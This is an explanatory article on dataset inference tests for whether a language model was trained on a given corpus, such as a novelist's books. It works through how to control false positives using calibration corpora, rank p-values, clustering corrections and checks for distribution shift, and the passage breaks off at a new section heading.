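# Controlling false positives when many corpora are tested for use in training a language model

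## How a corpus is tested for use in training

Dataset inference is a statistical test of whether a developer trained a language model on a particular corpus (a body of text from one owner or source, such as an author's books or a publisher's archive). Developers often keep their training sources private, so an outsider has to infer the answer from the model's behaviour. Because any one passage gives a very faint signal, the test combines the signals from hundreds or thousands of passages into a single p-value. A small p-value counts as evidence that the corpus was in the training data. Sometimes the p-value is small even though the developer never used the corpus, and the developer is then wrongly accused.

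*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted the test to language models and explained it through an imagined dispute. A novelist suspects that a developer trained a model on her books, but she has no access to the training data. An arbiter, a trusted third party such as a law enforcement agency, can submit any passage to the model and see the probability the model assigned to each token, but cannot inspect the model's weights. The test is computed from these probabilities, so someone who sees only a chatbot's replies cannot run it in this form.

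### Scoring one passage

A language model processes text from left to right and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss on the training text, so the loss on a passage may help indicate whether the passage was in that text. A membership score is any number that is computed from the model's output on a passage and tends to differ between training text and unseen text.

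Perplexity, the simplest such score, is the exponential of the average loss. For a passage of L tokens, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, define it as

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it) )

with the sum running over all L tokens. Lower perplexity points towards training. Min-K%, which *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced, is the average log-probability of the K% of tokens that the model found least likely. The reasoning behind it is that an unseen passage will probably contain a few words that the model finds very surprising, and a passage from the training data will contain fewer of them. Here a higher value, closer to zero, points towards training.

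In a passage of ten tokens, a model might give eight tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the other two, an odd surname and an unusual verb, a probability of 0.01 each. The average loss is then 1.48, so the perplexity is 4.37, and Min-20% (the average log-probability of the two least likely tokens) is −4.61. If the developer had trained the model on this passage and training had raised the probability of each rare token to 0.05, perplexity would fall to 3.17 and Min-20% would rise to −3.00. Real differences are usually much smaller.

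Neither number is very informative alone, so the arbiter needs to compare it with results on unseen text of the same kind. A passage full of stock phrases has low perplexity whether or not the developer trained on it, and Maini and colleagues warn that thresholds on perplexity produce many false alarms for this reason.

### Why one passage is rarely enough

Researchers usually rate a membership score by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training passage as more like training text than a random unseen passage. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five scores on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public collection with a known held-out portion. No score had an AUC above 0.6 on anything other than computer code from GitHub.

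"Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?" attributes the weakness of tests for whether a text was used in training partly to how developers train these models. The dataset is enormous and the model passes over most of it about once, so each piece of text changes the model very little. "Unseen" text is also seldom wholly new. In held-out arXiv papers, on average 39% of seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data.

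Better scores help only to a limited extent. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained 128 reference models for each attack, to learn how the loss on each passage behaves with and without training on it. No arbiter could afford to do this for a commercial model. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model that had gone through its data once. Training one small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

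Results had changed little by October 2026, when *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on training and non-training text matched closely for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. On text from the main pre-training stage, perplexity averaged an AUC of 0.56 and Min-K% 0.57. An exception was GSM8K, a curated set of school maths problems, on which the more effective methods averaged 0.88. The number of copies in the training data did not explain the pattern. A novel is presumably closer to the web pages and academic papers in the study than to the maths problems, though the study did not include novels.

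### What pooling does

Suppose that membership scores vary from passage to passage with a standard deviation of 1, and that training shifts the average score by 0.1. This shift is too small to detect reliably from a single passage. If the scores follow a bell curve, it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53. Averaging over many passages reduces the noise. If the arbiter averages n suspect passages and n comparison passages, and the passages are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). With 100 passages in each set, the standard error is 0.14, which is larger than the shift. With 1,000, it is 0.045, so the shift is 2.24 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 13 times in 1,000.

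A thousand passages of 128 tokens come to roughly one novel. Maini and colleagues report that 1,000 passages were enough for all 20 parts of the Pile, and about 100 for more than half of them, so our novelist may have enough text. But the results in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) are less encouraging. In tests of pooling on arXiv papers with a Pythia model, the AUC was 0.50 for single sentences, 0.53 for paragraphs, 0.70 for whole papers and 0.94 for collections of 500 papers. Those 500 papers are about seven million tokens, far more than most novelists publish, and collections of a few dozen papers scored barely above chance. On posts from the forum Hacker News, even 500 documents gave an AUC of only 0.71, and results varied very widely between runs. These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Maini and colleagues, so an arbiter should not assume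 that one novel is enough.

### Dataset inference step by step

The procedure of Maini and colleagues, applied to the novelist, runs as follows.

1. **The two sets.** The novelist supplies a suspect set, passages from her published books, and a comparison set, passages that the developer cannot have had. Unpublished drafts are the standard suggestion. The two sets must be the same kind of text, and the comparison set must have stayed private. The arbiter splits each set at random into halves, A and B.

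2. **The scores.** The arbiter runs the A halves through the model and computes membership scores for every passage. Maini and colleagues use 52 of them, many of which overlap. Besides perplexity and Min-K% they include comparisons with a second model's perplexity, and with the model's own perplexity on a slightly altered copy of the passage.

3. **The aggregator.** No single score works on every kind of text. On Books3, the part of the Pile made up of books, perplexity had an AUC of 0.57 and Min-10% only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The arbiter therefore fits an aggregator, a rule that combines several scores into one. Here it is a linear regression: the arbiter labels suspect passages 0 and comparison passages 1, and the regression finds the weights that best predict the label.

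4. **The test.** The arbiter applies those weights, now fixed, to the B halves. Each passage gets one number, and if the developer used the books, the suspect passages should average closer to 0. A one-sided t-test divides the gap between the two averages by its standard error and converts the result into a p-value. It is one-sided because only a gap in that direction suggests training.

The split matters because a regression with 52 inputs will always find some difference between two sets of text, if only by chance. Only real differences found in the A halves should recur in the B halves, whatever their cause. The labels 0 and 1 mark which set a passage came from, not whether the developer used it, so if the drafts are clumsier than the finished books, the aggregator can learn to tell them apart by clumsiness. The choice of scores and the random seed for the split can also change the result.

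As an example of the last step, suppose the B halves hold 1,000 passages each. The average is 0.48 for the suspect set and 0.52 for the comparison set, and the standard deviation is 0.4 in both. The gap of 0.04 is a tenth of a standard deviation, as in the earlier arithmetic, so the t-statistic is 2.24 and the p-value is 0.013.

### Reading the p-value

The null hypothesis is that the developer did not use the suspect corpus in training. The arbiter provisionally accepts this and looks for evidence against it. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A p-value of 0.013 therefore means that an innocent developer would face a gap at least this large about 13 times in 1,000, provided that the test's assumptions hold. It does not mean that the developer has a 1.3% chance of being innocent. That probability also depends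 on how plausible the accusation was beforehand, which the test does not measure.

The arbiter chooses a threshold in advance and flags the corpus if the p-value falls below it. A false positive is flagging a corpus that the developer did not use, and a false negative is failing to flag one that it did. Power is the probability that the test flags a corpus that the developer used. A lower threshold gives fewer false positives but less power. With 1,000 passages in each set and a true shift of 0.1 standard deviations, power is 83% at a threshold of 0.1, 72% at 0.05 and 46% at 0.01. With 100 passages in each set and the same shift, power at a threshold of 0.05 is 17%.

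There is no agreed p-value threshold. Maini and colleagues use 0.1, while *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes the same kind of test with a threshold of 0.01, which allows a tenth as many false positives. A large p-value does not show that the developer left the corpus out of training. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) treats a test that does not reject the null hypothesis as inconclusive, which is correct when power may be as low as 17%.

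The threshold is also the test's nominal false positive rate, the rate it is supposed to have. The achieved false positive rate is how often the test actually flags unused corpora. The two agree only if the arbiter has the right null distribution, which is the distribution the test statistic would have if the developer had not used the corpus. Suppose that the novelist's drafts differ from her published books by 0.1 standard deviations on the final score only because an editor polished the books. With 1,000 passages in each set and a nominal rate of 5%, the test would flag an innocent developer 72% of the time. The calculation is the same as the one for power, and more passages would raise this rate further, because a t-test cannot separate a gap due to training from a gap due to editing.

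Experiments also show gaps between nominal and achieved rates. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, measured a related error rate, the share of flagged texts that were not used in training. With a target of 5%, their method's rate was 4.9% on one benchmark and an earlier method's was 13.1%.

### From one corpus to hundreds

A publishers' association or a collecting society might test several hundred corpora against the same model, rather than one novelist's. If it tests 500 corpora and the developer used none of them, an achieved false positive rate of exactly 5% will produce 25 false accusations on average. If the developer used 50 of the 500 and the test's power is 72%, the screen will flag about 36 corpora correctly and 22 or 23 wrongly, so nearly two in five accusations will be false. The threshold for a single test doesn't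 limit the chance of at least one false accusation in the whole screen (the family-wise error rate) or the expected share of accusations that are false (the false discovery rate).

If a court finds that a developer infringed copyright, the U.S. Code (2025) allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the AI company Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion over a list of 482,460 works, or about $3,000 a work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The list came from the pirate libraries that Anthropic had downloaded, so no statistical test was involved. A test showing that the books were used in training would not have established infringement anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion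 settlement with authors* (2026) explains that the judge had held that training on the books was fair use, and that the payment was for acquiring and storing pirated copies. But if the parties had drawn up such a list with a test whose achieved false positive rate was 5%, every 100,000 unused books they tested would have added about 5,000 wrong entries, worth about $15 million at the settlement's rate.

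Accusing a developer is also risky for the author. Under US copyright law, a court may order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. A case also takes time. Charles Graeber, one of the three main plaintiffs against Anthropic, is due about $3,100 for each of two books. In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026), he described more than two years of travel, discussion and "a lot of jobs passed up". He considers himself poorer for it, even though his side got a settlement. An author whose case rested on a false positive could spend just as long on it and then have to pay the developer's legal fees.

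## Estimating the null distribution from corpora known to be unused

The t-test at the end of dataset inference takes its null distribution from theory. It assumes that, for unused books, the gap between the two averages is pure noise, and that the spread of the passages gives the size of that noise. An editor's polish is enough to make this false. The arbiter can instead estimate the null distribution by collecting n known non-member corpora, called the calibration set, and running on each one exactly the same test that the novelist's books will face. The arbiter then checks where the novelist's result falls among the calibration results.

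Liu and colleagues mention two sources of such text: material created after the model's training cutoff, and private material that no web crawler could reach, such as internal company documents or unreleased creative works. For the novelist, the arbiter might recruit 99 other novelists who kept their drafts and whose books all came out after the developer had stopped collecting data.

The arbiter must test each calibration author exactly as the novelist is tested, with the same number of passages of the same length and the same scores. An arbiter who fits an aggregator to the novelist's passages and drafts must also fit a fresh one to each calibration author's passages and drafts. Flaws common to all authors then stop mattering. If editors polish everyone's prose about equally, for example, the resulting gap between passages and drafts also appears in the calibration results, and only a gap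 larger than usual counts against the developer.

### The rank p-value

Let S be the suspect corpus's result and S₁ to Sₙ the calibration results, arranged so that higher values point towards training. The rank p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration results that are at least as high as S) / (n + 1)

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the suspect itself. Suppose the arbiter has 99 calibration authors and two of them score at least as high as the novelist. Then p = 3/100 = 0.03. If 30 of them do, p = 0.31. If none does, p = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 calibration authors. Without the extra 1s, the formula would give p = 0 in that last case, even though an unused corpus comes top of a hundred about one time in a hundred.

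With 99 calibration corpora, the possible p-values are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Niu and colleagues point out that a threshold of 0.025 is therefore equivalent to one of 0.02, because no p-value lies between the two. At a threshold of 0.005, the test could never flag a corpus, even one the developer had trained on. A p-value of 0.001 needs at least 999 calibration corpora, which is a serious obstacle when screening hundreds of suspect corpora, because the thresholds have to be low.

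### Why the rank p-value is valid

The proof needs only one condition, exchangeability, which means that if the developer did not use the suspect corpus, swapping it with any calibration corpus leaves the joint distribution of the n + 1 results unchanged. Informally, someone who saw the results without names would have no reason to pick any one of them as the suspect's.

Assume first that no two results are equal, and sort all n + 1 from highest to lowest. By exchangeability the suspect is equally likely to land in any position, so its rank R takes each value from 1 to n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1). Exactly R − 1 calibration results lie above it, so p = R/(n + 1). The test flags the corpus when p ≤ α, which means when R ≤ α(n + 1). The number of ranks that satisfy this is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number, so

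probability of a false positive = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The formula counts tied results in the developer's favour, so ties can only raise p, and the bound still holds.

The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, and it doesn't require a large n or independent results. The results all come from the same model, so if that model predicts fiction unusually well, they all rise together and their ranks stay the same. For their own guarantee, Liu and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the known unseen texts and the texts under test are independent draws from a single distribution.

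Exchangeability can fail because authors differ in period, genre and fame. Niu and colleagues show that if no event's probability differs by more than δ between the real joint distribution and some exchangeable one, the false positive rate rises by at most δ. This bound is useful only if the arbiter has separate grounds for thinking that δ is small.

### Over retrainings or over corpora?

A false positive rate is how often a test would give a false positive if something were repeated, and there are two natural things to repeat here. The rate over retrainings is how often the test would flag the novelist's books if the developer repeatedly trained the model without them. The rate over corpora is how often the test would flag an unused corpus if we kept the model fixed and drew many such corpora. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning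 Models*, define a separate game for each set-up and warn that success rates from different games do not measure the same thing.

An accused developer would presumably care most about the false positive rate over retrainings, which is how likely the result would have been if the developer had left the book out. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, define the false positive rate this way and argue that known non-members cannot reveal it. In their "bad model" example, when the developer leaves a text x out of training, the model's loss on x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on luck in the training run. The loss on every other unused text is always 1. The test flags any text with a loss below 0.5. An auditor who tries the test on the other unused texts sees no false positives and estimates the rate as 0, although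 the true rate for x over retrainings is 1/2.

Ranking corrects this only on average. Suppose the arbiter ranks x with 99 of the ordinary texts and flags a suspect only when its rank p-value is 0.01. The test still flags x after half of all training runs, but it never flags any of the other 99, because too many texts tie with them. For a suspect picked at random from the hundred, the false positive rate is therefore 0.5%, within the nominal 1%. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the rate is at most the nominal one if the target is drawn at random from a set of candidates and the draw has no influence on the model. Calibration therefore controls the average rate over randomly drawn corpora, but it doesn't guarantee that rate for a particular author's work. This matters when an author comes forward because a chatbot's output seemed to draw on her plots, since her work was not chosen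 at random.

The problem can also come from the text rather than the training run. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) notes that a model may assign high confidence to an intrinsically easy item even when the developer never trained on it. In the extreme case, the membership score depends only on how predictable an author's prose is. A test with a threshold of 0.05 then flags the most predictable 5% of unused corpora after every retraining and never flags the rest. The false positive rate across corpora is 5%, as stated, but the rate across retrainings is 100% for one author in twenty and zero for everyone else. The 5% rate would not protect a developer accused by an author of highly formulaic romances.

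Experiments suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Using image data, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that attacks with a low false positive rate over a whole dataset had a rate up to several thousand times higher on unused items that closely resembled the flagged ones. They describe a hypothetical court case in which the auditor shows the judge a low average rate, the developer responds with a large batch of unused items of the same kind as the claimed ones, the test flags those too, and the judge dismisses the case. Their attacks judged single items, and pooling over a thousand passages may reduce the effect, but a test with a low average rate across corpora can still have a high rate on corpora of a particular kind.

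Hayes and colleagues came close to measuring the rate over retrainings directly for single passages, which required training more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. They trained each model on a random half of a fixed pool of text, so any given passage was left out of training for about half of the models. They used 128 models per attack, so roughly 64 were trained without the passage. If the true false positive rate for that passage were 5%, an estimate from 64 models would have a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, which is still crude. An outsider testing a commercial model would also lack the training data and the training code.

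Zhang and colleagues conclude that tests of this type cannot prove that a developer used a text. This seems right for the rate over retrainings, but that may not be the only useful rate. Courts accept the match probability in DNA evidence, which is a rate over people with the crime-scene sample held fixed, much as the rate over corpora holds the model fixed. Rezaei and Liu note that analysts adjust the match probability for population structure, because some gene variants are more common in some ethnic groups than in others. The equivalent here would be to calibrate the test of a romance novelist's work against work by other romance novelists. For an association that screens hundreds of corpora against one model, the rate over corpora is the relevant one because it determines how many unused corpora the association will wrongly report as used, though it gives weaker support for a single accusation.

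### Why the corpus has to be the unit

Ninety-nine comparable novelists are hard to find, but taking many passages from fewer novelists does not make up for the shortage. Passages by one author share a vocabulary, a period and often a set of characters, so a thousand of them hold much less information about how unused authors vary than a thousand passages by a thousand authors. If ten novelists supply 1,000 passages each, ranking the 10,000 passages or running a t-test on them therefore gives far smaller p-values than the data support.

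The usual measure of this is the intra-cluster correlation ρ, the share of the total variance in passage scores that comes from differences between authors. Suppose each passage score has variance σ², and any two passages by the same author have covariance ρσ². The sum of m passages by that author then has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

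variance of the average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The bracket is called the design effect. With 1,000 passages and a correlation of only 0.01, it equals 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99, so the true standard error is √10.99 ≈ 3.3 times the one a passage-level t-test uses. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, give nearly the same figure to warn medical researchers who assign whole hospitals or classrooms to a treatment.

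A one-sided t-test at a nominal 5% level flags the corpus when the gap between the averages exceeds 1.645 estimated standard errors. If the estimated standard error is 3.3 times too small, the gap only has to exceed 0.50 true standard errors, which happens by chance about 31% of the time. That rate applies to comparing 1,000 passages by one unused author with 1,000 by another. With 10,000 passages each, the false positive rate is 43%. Both rates use a correlation of 0.01, assumed for illustration, and the real correlation will depend on the membership score and the genre.

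Comparing the novelist's books with her own drafts avoids much of this, because whatever is peculiar to her appears on both sides and cancels out. But if the drafts belong to different novels from the published books, passages still cluster by book, because those from the same novel share a setting and characters.

Researchers who evaluate language models face the same problem with benchmark questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for the groups made standard errors up to three times larger on real data. The method it recommends, clustered standard errors, estimates the variation between groups from the data, so it can't be used for a single suspect author, who is only one group. The method is also unreliable with small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes how confidence intervals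 based on the central limit theorem fail for clustered questions, and the intervals it examines include those built from clustered standard errors.

Nugent and Kleinman's simulations point to a simpler solution, a plain t-test on the cluster averages. They generated 10,000 data sets with no true effect for each combination of cluster size, number of clusters and correlation within clusters. The t-test's false positive rate stayed close to the nominal 5% in every case. The likelihood ratio test, a standard method, gave too many false positives with 20 clusters of 50 observations, even at correlations of 0.01 to 0.02. Reducing each author to a single number before any comparison accounts for the correlation within authors, and the rank p-value does this when the arbiter ranks corpora.

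Niu and colleagues follow the same principle with BookTection, a benchmark of excerpts from 165 books with about 34 passages each, by treating the book as the unit. Sixty of the books count as non-members, so even if all 60 went into the calibration set, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/61, or 0.016. Ranking their 2,000 or so passages instead would seem to allow p-values of 0.0005, but nearly all of that precision would be false. If the test is for use of an author's work and the author has several books, even the book is too small a unit.

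Counting corpora rather than passages also lowers power. In the example with 1,000 passages and a correlation of 0.01, the averages of unused authors have a standard deviation of 0.105, measured in passage-level standard deviations, which is larger than a shift of 0.1 from training. If the averages follow a bell curve and the calibration set is large, the test detects a used corpus only 24% of the time at a threshold of 0.05. Unlimited text from every author would raise this only to 26%, because the differences between authors remain. To detect used corpora more often, the arbiter needs a score that varies less between unused authors, such as the gap between an author's books and the same author's drafts.

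### Luck in the choice of calibration corpora

The false positive rate in the proof above is an average over everything random in the procedure, including the choice of calibration corpora, but an arbiter has only one calibration set. With 99 corpora and a threshold of 0.05, the test flags any suspect that beats the fifth-highest calibration result. If the arbiter happened to recruit authors whose corpora have unusually low scores, that cut-off is too low, and every later suspect has more than a 5% chance of beating it.

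*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact distribution of the achieved false positive rate. If the corpora are independent draws from one population and there are no ties, the rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. For n = 99 and α = 0.05, this is Beta(5, 95), with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.022. About 44% of calibration sets give a rate above 5%, nearly one in ten above 8%, and one in forty above 10%.

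*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) notes that, in practice, the same score gets different p-values from different calibration sets, and its simulation closely matches the Beta distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of that distribution, while the distribution's tail gives the chance of a bad calibration set.

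This kind of bad luck doesn't average out if the arbiter uses the same calibration set for the whole screen. If the achieved rate is 8%, a screen of 500 unused corpora will produce about 40 false accusations instead of 25, and the arbiter won't be able to tell from the p-values.

### How many calibration corpora are enough

When α(n + 1) is a whole number, the variance of the Beta distribution simplifies to α(1 − α)/(n + 2). If the arbiter wants the achieved rate to have a standard deviation of at most s, the calibration set therefore needs

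n ≥ α(1 − α)/s² − 2

corpora. For a threshold of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01, this gives 0.0475/0.0001 − 2 = 473. Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many. Lower thresholds are more demanding, because the precision depends on how many calibration results lie beyond the cut-off. Bates and colleagues note that the relative spread shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα). It takes about 25 results beyond the cut-off to bring the standard deviation down to a fifth of the threshold, and about 100 to bring it down to a tenth.

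| Threshold | Fewest corpora with which a flag is possible | Corpora for a standard deviation of one fifth of the threshold | Corpora for one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | about 475 | about 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 99 | about 2,475 | about 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 999 | about 25,000 | about 100,000 |

A large authors' association may be able to find several hundred novelists whose books are known to be unused, but it's probably not possible to find that many unused publishers' archives. With only a dozen unused archives, the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or 0.077, so a test at the 0.05 level can't flag any archive.

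An arbiter with a modest calibration set can settle for a one-sided assurance by choosing a stricter cut-off than the rate it wants to guarantee, though this again reduces power. With 99 corpora, flagging only suspects with a p-value of 0.02 or less gives an achieved false positive rate that follows Beta(2, 98), which is below 5% for 96% of calibration sets. At least 59 corpora are needed for 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, and with only 59 the suspect must score higher than all of them. (The chance that none of the 59 is in the top 5% of the population is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 0.05.)

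Bates and colleagues' adjustment holds at every threshold at once, so it suits an arbiter who wants to report a p-value rather than a yes or no. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

### Ranks, t-tests and permutations

A t-test can treat each corpus, rather than each passage, as one observation. The arbiter takes the n calibration results, one for each corpus, and calculates how many standard deviations the suspect lies above their average. This accounts for clustering of passages within a corpus, and the test has no minimum p-value. With 99 calibration corpora and a suspect four standard deviations above their average, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.00007, whereas the rank p-value can't go below 0.01.

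The difference comes entirely from the assumption that corpus results follow a bell curve far into the tail, where 99 corpora provide no data. If the results followed a heavier-tailed curve, such as Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, an unused corpus would land that far out about 3 times in 1,000, more than 40 times as often as the t-test implies. Averaging over many passages doesn't guarantee a bell curve, because it reduces the variation within authors but not between them. With only 20 or 30 calibration corpora, a t-test on corpus results may still be worth reporting alongside the rank p-value, as long as readers don't take its small p-values literally.

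Permutation is a third way to get a null distribution. The arbiter shuffles the labels "suspect" and "calibration" among the units many times, recomputes the test statistic after each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original. This doesn't require a normal distribution, but it does assume that the units are exchangeable, so the result depends on which units the arbiter shuffles. If the units are whole corpora and only one is the suspect, the suspect label can go in only n + 1 places, and the result is the rank p-value again. Shuffling passages between authors can give arbitrarily small p-values, but it treats passages by different authors as interchangeable. In the example with a correlation of 0.01, it would wrongly flag about 31% of unused authors, just as the passage-level t-test does.

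Niu and colleagues use a test that shuffles documents to compare the scores of a target collection of 30 to 100 documents with those of known non-members. Their measure is the energy statistic, which is twice the average distance between scores from different groups minus the average distance within each group. Their guarantee requires all the documents to be jointly exchangeable when the null hypothesis is true. This is reasonable if the target documents and the known non-members come from the same mixed pool, as in their experiments on scientific papers. It is doubtful for a publisher's archive, where the papers share a field and a house style. If scores for papers from the same publisher had a correlation of 0.05, a shuffle test on the difference in averages would reject about 25% of the time at a nominal 5% when comparing 100 papers from one unused publisher with 100 from another.

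The energy statistic also responds to differences in spread and shape, which a t-test can miss. This could help if the developer used only part of a collection. But a collection that the model predicts unusually badly can give as small a p-value as one it predicts unusually well, so the arbiter has to check which way the scores differ before treating a rejection as evidence of training.

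## When the known non-members differ from the suspect corpus

The rank p-value is valid only if an unused suspect corpus is exchangeable with the calibration corpora. This is hard to arrange, because an arbiter can be sure that a text is unused only if it is too recent, too private or too artificial for the developer to have collected, and the same feature may change its membership scores. A difference in date, style, topic or source that changes scores without any training on the text is called a distribution shift.

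The direction of the error depends partly on how the arbiter combines the scores. With a single fixed score such as perplexity, comparison text that is harder to predict than the suspect text makes an innocent developer look guilty, and comparison text that is easier to predict hides real training. With a fitted aggregator, a stable difference in either direction can lead to a false accusation, because the regression can give any score a negative weight. If unused suspect passages are less predictable than the comparison passages, the regression will use low predictability to identify the suspect set, and the t-test on the B halves will still be significant.

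### Text from after the training cutoff

A model can't have trained on text written after its developer stopped collecting data. But this newer text mentions events, people and products that the model has never encountered, so the model tends to predict it less well. Older suspect text then looks like training text by comparison, which makes a false accusation more likely.

Maini and colleagues showed this in 2024 with WikiMIA, a benchmark that pairs older Wikipedia articles, which Pythia had trained on, with articles from 2023 onwards. Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA, but close to 0.5 on Wikipedia text from the training and validation parts of the Pile, which come from the same period. When they replaced WikiMIA's older articles with the Pile's validation text, so that Pythia had trained on neither set, the AUC was still about 0.7.

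If scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.7 corresponds to a shift of 0.74 standard deviations, over seven times the training effect of 0.1 in the earlier examples. A t-test at the 0.05 level would flag an innocent developer about 76% of the time with 20 independent passages on each side, and almost always with 100.

More recently, Shi and colleagues built a second version of OLMo-Detect with a deliberate mismatch between the training and non-training text. None of the 15 methods that work without labelled examples was robust to this mismatch, and AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

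An arbiter can narrow the time gap by comparing text from just before the model's training cutoff with text from just after it. Meeus and colleagues did this for the open model OpenLLaMA, using arXiv papers from the month before and the month after its February 2023 cutoff. Simple classifiers couldn't tell the two sets apart, so little distribution shift remained.

With a fixed score, the remaining errors mostly favour the developer. The developer may have copied arXiv long before it finished collecting other data, so the "before" papers may be unused too. Stated cutoffs are also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledges using some data from after its official cutoff, so some of the "after" papers may be training text. With a fitted aggregator, a model trained on only the "after" papers could show a significant gap, leading to a false accusation about the "before" papers.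 The method also covers only a narrow window of time, so it suits a newspaper better than a novelist who publishes every few years. Even for a newspaper, a result for one month's articles is little evidence about the rest of the archive.

### Unpublished drafts

Drafts that never left the author's possession were not used in training, and they share the author, plot and most of the vocabulary of the published book. But they have not been professionally edited, which biases the test towards false accusation. Zhang and colleagues add that drafts may differ from the final version in completeness and structure.

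Comparison text can produce a false positive even when it is as polished as the suspect text. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues shuffled one blogger's posts, divided them at random into three sets, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on only the first. Ordinary dataset inference, run on the two unused sets, should have found no evidence of training, but its p-value was 0.002 with five passages per post and below 0.001 with ten or more.

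Clustering probably causes this. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute it to a small distribution shift, since each post has its own subject, but a random split produces no systematic shift. Passages from one post resemble each other, and if the procedure divided passages at random, as it normally does, many posts contributed to both the A and the B halves. The regression could then learn the subjects of the posts that fell on each side, and the t-test would count every passage as independent evidence. If so, splitting and testing by whole posts would solve the problem, but matching the text more carefully would not.

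Another weakness of drafts is that the accuser supplies them. Zhao and colleagues warn that an author could hand over a different kind of text on purpose to create a gap. An arbiter would want evidence of when the author wrote each draft, such as dated files or correspondence with an editor.

### Edited copies

An author without drafts could change a word in each published sentence and use the edited sentences as comparison text. They are new, so the developer almost certainly didn't train on them, and they match the originals in author, subject and length.

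Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested this kind of control on models whose training data are public. The developers of OLMo-2 and Pythia publish their pre-training corpora, and a public index called infini-gram gives the exact number of times any sentence occurs in each. Nik Khah could therefore count the copies of every original and confirm that each edited version occurred nowhere. (The counts are minimums, because a copy with different punctuation doesn't register. The index also omits a short final stage of OLMo-2's training.)

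The original sentences were 10 to 16 words long and came from the middle of six novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*. In 92 of them, Nik Khah replaced one content word with a near-synonym of the same register, such as "cottage" for "house". OLMo-2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters each gave the original a lower loss in at least 92% of pairs. The median gap in loss was about 0.4 per token, so the original's tokens were roughly 1.5 times as probable on average.

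If the models had memorised the novels, this gap should grow with the number of copies. In the two smaller models, the gap was the same, within noise, for sentences with a few copies and sentences with hundreds. In the largest model it rose from 0.33 to 0.57, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Nik Khah concludes that the gap mostly measures the novelist's choice of words. Jane Austen's own word fits her sentence better than a substitute does, and a model trained on a lot of English predicts it better.

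A test that picks the version the model predicts better would be right for over 90% of these pairs, and would presumably pick the original about as often for a novel that the developer had never used. Pooling the pairs makes this worse, because if the model predicts the original better in 85 of 92 pairs, a simple sign test gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Nik Khah also measured the effect of changing the controls while keeping the same training text, 12 famous lines that included the openings of well-known novels. The loss of the smallest OLMo-2 model separated these lines from edited versions with an AUC of 0.83, and from ordinary modern sentences written for the study with an AUC of 0.94. The median loss was 1.90 for the famous lines, 2.69 for the edits and 3.57 for the modern sentences. With so few lines, the confidence intervals overlap (0.65 to 0.98 for the edits and 0.85 to 1.00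 for the modern sentences), so the difference of 0.11 is a rough estimate. The higher AUC for the modern sentences is unsurprising, because they differ from the famous lines in register and share none of their wording.

### The same sentence in two models

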